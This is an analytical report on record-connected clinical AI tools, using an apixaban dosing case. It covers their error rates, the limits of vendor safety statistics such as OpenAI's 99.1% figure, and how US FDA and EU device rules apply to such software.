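Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025 and found that retrieval reduced invented or false statements by 30% to 50%. That figure can mislead when applied to patient records, because much of the work retrieved guidelines and papers, and real-world validation was limited. In the Stanford tests of chart search, the main problem was omitted information, which reducing invented statements does not fix.

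Hospitals that run these systems have mostly measured money and time. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR will save Stanford $6 million in its first year, but they did not try to quantify the benefit to patients.

The nearest thing to outcome evidence is a study of 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, but patients' own reports of how they felt afterwards didn't differ significantly between the groups. The tool checked the current visit and did not search older records, so the result only suggests what record access might do.

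Access to outside records without AI has a longer history, but the evidence on it has the same gap. In 2015, Hersh and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of health information exchange and found some low-quality evidence that it reduced repeat tests, but no studies that measured deaths or illness.

One reason for the gap is the size of the trial required. If record access halved the share of patients on the wrong apixaban dose, from 10% to 5%, a trial with the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level could detect the change with about 430 patients in each group. If the better doses then reduced serious bleeds from 3.0% to 2.7%, detecting that difference would take about 48,000 patients in each group. These rates are illustrative, but the difference in trial size is why hospitals should at least count wrong doses and missed interactions, which a trial of ordinary size can measure.

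### Errors that come with the record

A system that reads a patient's chart also reads any errors in it. Wang and colleagues (2017) traced the text of 23,630 progress notes at UCSF and found that clinicians had typed only 18% of it. They had copied 46% from elsewhere, and the software had imported the rest. Copied text takes the date of the new note, so old information can look current. If a nurse recorded a patient's weight as 58 kg in 2023 and doctors have copied the figure into every note since, a system that prefers the newest note will report it as the patient's current weight.

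Repeated text also makes important information harder to find. In one BRIE example, a model given recent notes contradicted itself about whether a patient had undergone a bone marrow biopsy, even though its input contained the biopsy report, among duplicated passages with unclear dates.

**Medicine lists** are often wrong. Cornish and colleagues (2005) compared the medicines that a Toronto hospital ordered for 151 newly admitted patients with a careful history of what they took at home. More than half the patients had at least one unintended difference, most often a missing drug. Record-keeping has changed since then, but patients still stop drugs without telling anyone and buy others without a prescription.

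The model can add its own mistakes. Sayres and colleagues found answers that treated discontinued drugs as current, and one that retrieved the right dose and number of doses a day but multiplied them incorrectly. A longer record also contains more old information that the model can mistake for current, and the study's automated rater flagged problems with dates in 5.7% of answers based on full notes, compared with 2.8% of those based on the short summary.

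The model also accepted physically impossible heights and weights. An error like this could change the apixaban patient's dose. He weighs 58 kg (128 pounds), and if a clerk had typed 128 into the kilogram field, the system would count only one condition and recommend 5 mg.

A second program that reviews each answer may help. When Sayres and colleagues added one, the rate of date problems fell by 98%. But the same rater identified what the program should fix and counted the problems that remained, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

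Shah and colleagues estimate that summaries from ChatEHR, which Stanford clinicians use on live charts, contained an average of 0.73 statements that the record didn't support and 1.60 that contradicted it. These results look much worse than BRIE's 99.2% partly because they count errors per summary, while BRIE's figure is the percentage of facts that were sound. At BRIE's rate, a summary with 100 facts would still contain an average of 0.8 unsupported ones.

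True but irrelevant history can also mislead. One patient in the Google study asked how to treat skin redness. The model considered only the skin and swelling problems already on the patient's list and did not suggest seeing a doctor for a diagnosis. A clinician marked this as potentially harmful. Another patient asked about care after a shave biopsy, and the model assumed the question was about a biopsy from three years earlier. A doctor who has just read a long chart can make the same kind of mistake, but a generic answer can't because it doesn't use the patient's history.

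Charts also contain opinions. Sun and colleagues (2022) found that Black patients at a Chicago medical centre had 2.5 times the odds of white patients of having a negative description, such as "noncompliant", in their notes. A system that retrieves such a description and repeats it in a summary passes it to doctors who might never have opened the original note.

### When clinicians trust the answer too much

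Clinicians don't catch all of these errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 US clinicians diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them an explanation of the predictions didn't significantly reduce that drop.

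The explanations in that experiment were highlighted areas on X-rays, which are harder to check than a citation to a note. Citations may therefore help doctors catch false statements better than the highlights did, but not omissions such as the missing weight. In a required video, Stanford tells ChatEHR users to verify answers, but a doctor who verified everything against a 400-note chart would save no time.

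When the software calculates a dose, it could show the inputs beside the result, such as "age 82, creatinine 1.3 on 4 November, weight not found", so the doctor can see in seconds that a value is missing. This works for rules with a few known inputs. It is much harder for an open question such as "What should I know about this patient?", because nobody can list in advance what the answer should contain.

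### Who loses when records are missing

Patients who use several hospitals stand to gain the most from connected records and to lose the most when the connection fails. Bourgeois and colleagues (2010) found that 31% of adults who sought acute care in Massachusetts over five years went to two or more hospitals, and that these patients accounted for more than half of all visits. If patient matching fails for one of these patients, the system may work from the least complete of their charts.

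People with little or no digital record face a similar problem. They may have moved from another country, gone years without seeing a doctor, or used a clinic that keeps paper files. At best, the system gives them the same general answer it would give anyone, and at worst it treats missing information as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The experiments provide little evidence about such patients. BRIE included only patients with at least 100 notes. The Google researchers selected people who had called their care teams with medical questions, which favours those who already have one. Only 3.0% of their patients were recorded as Hispanic, compared with 19.5% of the US population, although the records gave no ethnicity for about 40% of the patients.

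Patients lose more by hiding records from their doctors than by blocking only the AI tool. A patient who opts out of research loses nothing directly, but if many similar patients also opt out, nobody will find out how well the system works for that group.

Clinical AI can answer questions accurately in a less widely spoken language, at least when the whole record is in that language. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of questions correctly, although Finnish has only about five million speakers. Rewording a question sometimes changed whether the model answered correctly, as it did in 38 of 1,664 pairs of questions with the same meaning.

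Mixed-language records are probably harder to search. If one clinic writes in Spanish and the doctor searches in English, a keyword search for "bleeding" won't find "sangrado". An embedding model trained on both languages might, but a hospital should test this on its own notes, including the abbreviations.

A hospital can also use complete charts to test how the system handles missing information. It can take a case like the apixaban one, delete the patient's weight from a copy of the chart and ask for the dose again. If the system still recommends a dose without asking for the weight, it isn't safe for patients whose charts have real gaps.

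## What a system can safely claim, with and without the record

A vendor can support the claim that a record-connected system finds and summarises much of what is in a patient's chart. No published trial yet supports the claim that such a system makes patients healthier. OpenAI's physician ratings partly support the intermediate claim that the system's advice fits the patient. A vendor's choice of claim also matters legally, because software can become a regulated medical device when its maker offers it for advice about individual patients.

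### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Data the system needs | Evidence the claim needs | Wording that overstates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports what guidelines say | Current guidelines and drug labels | Checks that each cited passage supports the statement and is the latest version | "Evidence-based advice for your patient" |
| It summarises this chart faithfully | The chart, and a list of what the search covered | Clinicians who know the chart count both invented and omitted facts | "The patient's complete history" |
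| Its advice fits this patient | The guideline, plus a current value for everything the advice depends on | Clinicians compare the advice with the right action on real charts, including charts with gaps | "Safe" or "personalised", with no account of what was missing |
| It improves outcomes | Whatever the system uses in routine care | A controlled trial that measures patients' health | "Improves care", when the study measured time saved |

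For the 82-year-old man who may need apixaban, a system that makes only the first claim gives his doctor the label's dosing rule. To make the second claim, it has to report his age, weight and creatinine as the chart records them, with dates. To make the third, it has to give the right dose for him today, which also requires detecting an outdated weight or an interacting drug.

Evidence that a system gets one kind of claim right does not show that it gets another kind right. A system can quote a drug label accurately but apply it to an outdated weight from 2023, or it can summarise the chart accurately but misread the rule.

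Connecting the record matters most for the second and third claims, but it isn't always necessary for the third. If the doctor types in the right values, a system without access to the chart can calculate the same dose. The warning tool in Nairobi reduced clinicians' errors without searching older records. A connection to the record is therefore not evidence of a product's quality.

Publicity often overstates results. The Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on a benchmark where physicians' written answers scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, which Becker's notes as a conflict of interest. The result shows only that the model scored higher than physicians on OpenAI's benchmark, which is a much narrower claim than the headline. In OpenAI's announcement,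 UCSF's chief executive was more careful, saying the Epic connection has "the potential to reduce time spent synthesizing data".

### What a citation shows

A citation identifies the document a statement is supposed to have come from. If the system reports that the man weighs 58 kg and cites a nurse's note, his doctor can open the note and confirm the figure. The doctor can't determine from the note whether another clinic has weighed the patient since, or whether 2.5 mg is the right dose.

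A model may cite a source that it did not use to reach its answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, the review of 157 medical RAG studies, cites research showing that a model may produce a statement first and then attach a source that happens to agree with it. This hardly matters when a doctor is checking a patient's weight, but it matters more for a treatment recommendation, where the doctor may take the citation as the reason for the advice.

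A citation also can't point to a document the search never reached. What OpenAI's Epic plugin can read depends partly on the user's permissions, so two doctors could ask the same question about the same patient and get different answers, both correctly cited.

### What "99.1% safe" means

OpenAI's September 2026 figure is an average of 4,363 physician ratings across 27 clinical uses. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the lowest score, 97.9% over 284 tasks, was for reviewing medication history and safety.

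Besides medication review, the uses included imaging reviews, diagnostic guidance, risk scores, patient education materials and requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance. Many of these uses scored 100%. An error in an insurance form is less likely to look unsafe than an error in a dose, so the average is a poor guide to any one use.

OpenAI identifies the raters only as physicians. It works with hundreds of physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties, but does not say how many rated these responses, whether several rated the same response, or how often they agreed. It also does not say whether the charts belonged to real patients, how many hospitals they came from, or what counted as "safe".

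The medication figure is the most relevant to a case like the apixaban dose. Of 284 tasks, 97.9% is 278, which leaves six rated unsafe if each task received one rating. A sample of this size leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. With $\hat p = 278/284$, $n = 284$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} = 95.5\% \text{ to } 99.0\%$$

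The best estimate is therefore 21 unsafe answers per 1,000, with a plausible range from 10 to 45. At this rate, a hospital that ran 500 medication reviews a day would get about 11 unsafe answers. Some would do no harm because a clinician would notice them.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If OpenAI's team wrote several tasks about each chart, one misleading chart could cause several failures. If there were four tasks per chart, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the sample would carry as much information as about 150 independent tasks, and the interval would widen to roughly 94.1% to 99.3%.

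It is also unclear whether medication review is really less safe than the other uses. If every use had the same underlying rate of unsafe answers, about 0.9%, a set of 284 tasks would contain six or more unsafe answers about 4% of the time. With 27 uses, one such result would not be surprising. Still, medicine lists are often wrong or out of date, so a lower score for medication review is plausible.

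### What a safety rating leaves out

A physician can rate an answer safe when it is vague, incomplete or no better than what the doctor already knew. "Check the patient's weight before choosing a dose" is safe advice even if the system failed to find the weight in the chart. OpenAI's figure does not show how many answers were fully right, how serious the unsafe ones were, or how the answers compared with those of a doctor working without the tool.

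*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 patients, sampled from more than two million adults in north-west England. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem and about 17% of those who had none, but it identified all the issues and the right responses in only 46.9% of patients. Most failures came from applying knowledge badly to the patient's circumstances rather than from gaps in drug knowledge.

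That result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 97.9%. The researchers used a different system, deliberately included complicated patients, and relied on one clinician's judgement. They also asked a harder question, which a hospital buying a medication tool should ask too, because a review that catches one of a patient's two dangerous interactions may falsely reassure staff about the other.

The choice of test cases can matter as much as the question. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports on a Mount Sinai study of OpenAI's consumer product, soon after its January launch. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 interactions. ChatGPT Health directed 52% of true emergencies to later outpatient care, sometimes after correctly describing the warning signs.

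The Mount Sinai cases were written for the test, so the result concerns the product's advice, not its use of connected records. OpenAI has also changed the product since. But an average score can easily hide failures on rare emergencies. If 2% of a test's questions were emergencies, a system that mishandled half of them and got everything else right would score 99%.

OpenAI has published two other sets of ratings, and neither tests the record connection. Before it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to Becker's. That product cannot connect to Epic. The tasks were different, so the 0.5-point difference from 99.1% doesn't show that adding the record made answers less safe.

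The other set tested answers drawn from public sources, so it is evidence for the first claim in the table. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that physicians rated the accuracy "good" or better for 98.6% of answers based on DailyMed, a collection of drug labels, and for 93.2% of those based on Medicare's coverage rules. Medicare's rules were the hardest source, and about one in 15 answers based on them was rated below "good", even though the task was only to report what a document says.

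### How published studies test for safety

Published research provides little evidence for the stronger claims. Of the 157 studies in the 2026 review, only two were prospective clinical studies, and three covered systems in real use or monitored them after launch. Twenty-one (13.4%) clearly retrieved from health records. The review by Yang and colleagues found almost the same share, although the two reviews selected their studies differently.

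| What the studies checked | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of retrieval, separately from the answer | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| Safety, as a formal measure | 45 of 157 (28.7%) |
| Whether retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 (7.6%) |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (5.7%) |
| Agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 that used them (27.7%) |

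All 157 systems retrieved documents, but 110 of the studies did not measure retrieval separately. If such a system gives a wrong dose, its developers can't tell whether the search missed the patient's weight or the model failed to use it. For a system that reads charts, the lack of tests with conflicting evidence may be a bigger problem, since two hospitals' medication lists for the same patient often differ.

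Researchers also measured safety in different ways. Of the 45 studies that measured it, 22 mainly used general scores for safety or harm. Ten looked at specific clinical dangers, such as prescribing a drug the patient shouldn't take or sending home a patient who needs emergency care. Six treated invented or unsupported statements as the safety problem. Two systems could therefore both score 95% for "safety" on tests that measure very different things.

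The human ratings are weaker evidence because there are few figures on how often raters agreed. If one doctor calls an answer safe and another calls it dangerous, an average doesn't show that they disagreed. OpenAI's announcement also lacks these figures.

These percentages describe what researchers reported, and some may have run checks they left out of their papers. The review also covers few commercial products. A vendor may have better evidence than the literature suggests, but no one else can rely on it until the vendor publishes it or at least shows it to the hospital.

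### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
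2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads these criteria but isn't legally binding. Under the first criterion, software can use a radiologist's written report but not interpret the scan. It can also use a single glucose result, but not the stream of readings from a continuous monitor.

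Under the third criterion, the software can offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments, but cannot direct the doctor's decision. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a law firm's commentary by Gonzalez and Newberger, FDA in 2022 treated software that gave a single answer instead of a list as a device. FDA still holds that a specific output fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can withdraw this policy. A company that builds a product on it therefore takes a risk it would not face if the law itself had changed.

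The fourth criterion is the most demanding for a record-connected system. FDA recommends that the developer identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs the software needs, and describe how it was validated. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A system that assumes a normal weight for the apixaban patient without flagging the gap would do badly on this criterion.

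One of the FDA's examples is close to a chart-search tool. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor can't see which information the software took from the record or which factors drove the recommendation, and doesn't know enough about the data behind it to tell whether the results apply to their patients.

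A dose calculator with three inputs can meet these recommendations more easily than a general chat tool. The developer of a chat tool could limit it to certain tasks or to summarising the chart, a function that FDA says can stay outside the device rules.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the doctor has too little time to check its reasoning. FDA therefore considers software a device if it detects sepsis or stroke from the record and raises an alarm. The same chat window could answer a routine question about last year's scan and an urgent one about a collapsing patient, so the vendor needs to state which uses it intends and design the product accordingly.

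**Advice to patients** falls outside the exclusion, since the third criterion requires a professional user. Software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about treating a disease is a device in FDA's view, although FDA leaves many low-risk products alone under other policies. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" may not be enough, because FDA can also judge intended use from advertising and what the maker designed the software to do.

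FDA has not yet settled how it will evaluate generative AI in devices. On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that its 26 questions extend to AI agents. Under the approach it describes, risk would depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but wants FDA to refine it (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

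According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. A vendor whose software falls outside the device rules shouldn't present that exemption as FDA approval. The FDA has not reviewed the product, so the hospital has to check the evidence itself. The end of the federal disclosure duty for certified software will make that harder for some tools.

### The stricter test in the European Union

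Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. The manufacturer's instructions and advertising help determine that purpose. The regulation has no equivalent of the fourth US criterion, so software can be a device even when the doctor can check every step of its reasoning.

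In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a situation very close to the apixaban case. It held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The ruling applied the previous device law, but the current definition of a device is at least as broad.

Software that only stores, transmits or looks up records is usually not a medical device. A language model that summarises a chart is harder to classify, because choosing what to include goes beyond a simple search. A vendor that wants to stay outside medical device rules would do best to build software that returns dated extracts and does not rank treatments.

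Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in these classes before it is sold. A hospital that builds its own tool may qualify for an exemption, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, including those for classifying software.

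The EU's AI Act adds further duties, on several dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and copyright duties for companies that supply general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 August 2027, in the Act as passed in 2024 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices that need a notified body |

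The high-risk duties include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping logs and making human oversight possible. Hospitals that use such a device must follow its instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for AI in devices to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A hospital's contract with its vendor should state which date the vendor is working to and what the vendor will do if the device's class changes.

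### How one answer changes a product's status

The apixaban case shows how the rules tighten as software moves from general information to advice about one person. The table gives the likely result for each kind of answer, assuming the maker intends and advertises the software for that use.

| What the software provides | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The label's dosing rule, to a doctor | Not a device | Usually not a device |
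| The man's age, weight and creatinine, copied from his chart with dates | Not a device | Usually not a device |
| Dose options for him, with the inputs used and any that are missing | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, class IIa or higher |
| "Give 2.5 mg twice daily", to his doctor | Probably outside enforcement if it follows the label and meets the other criteria | Device, class IIa or higher |
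| "Take 2.5 mg twice daily", to him | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| An alarm that he may be having a stroke | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |

In the United States, the developer has a good case that the dose recommendation to a doctor falls outside the device rules, because FDA's examples of software outside those rules include advice on using a drug in line with its approved label. That case would be harder to make if the recommendation departed from the label or relied on a pattern the model had found in other patients' charts.

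A vendor can cross one of these lines without changing its code. If it sells a chart-search tool for finding old results and then advertises it for choosing doses, it has changed the tool's intended use. A hospital should therefore check new marketing material and updates against the use it approved.

### A model statement of limits

Users need to see the limits of an answer as they read it. The system can show limits that change with each question, such as missing records, beside the answer and link to the details of testing. The hospital, dates and figures in the following example are invented.

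> This tool searched Hospital A's notes, medicines and laboratory results from 4 December 2024 to 4 December 2026, records sent by Clinic B, and the current US label for apixaban. Hospital C did not reply, so its records are missing. The tool cannot read scanned pages or records that a patient or another institution has withheld. It found no weight from the past 12 months, and a current weight is needed before choosing a dose. Hospital A's records are current to 08:00 today. Clinic B's medicine list is dated 12 September 2026, and the patient may have changed medicines since. Our clinicians checked the tool's answers for 300 adults treated here between March and June 2026 and found that they left out about one relevant fact in five. We have not tested the tool on children, pregnant patients or people with fewer than 20 notes, and we do not know whether it improves patients' health.
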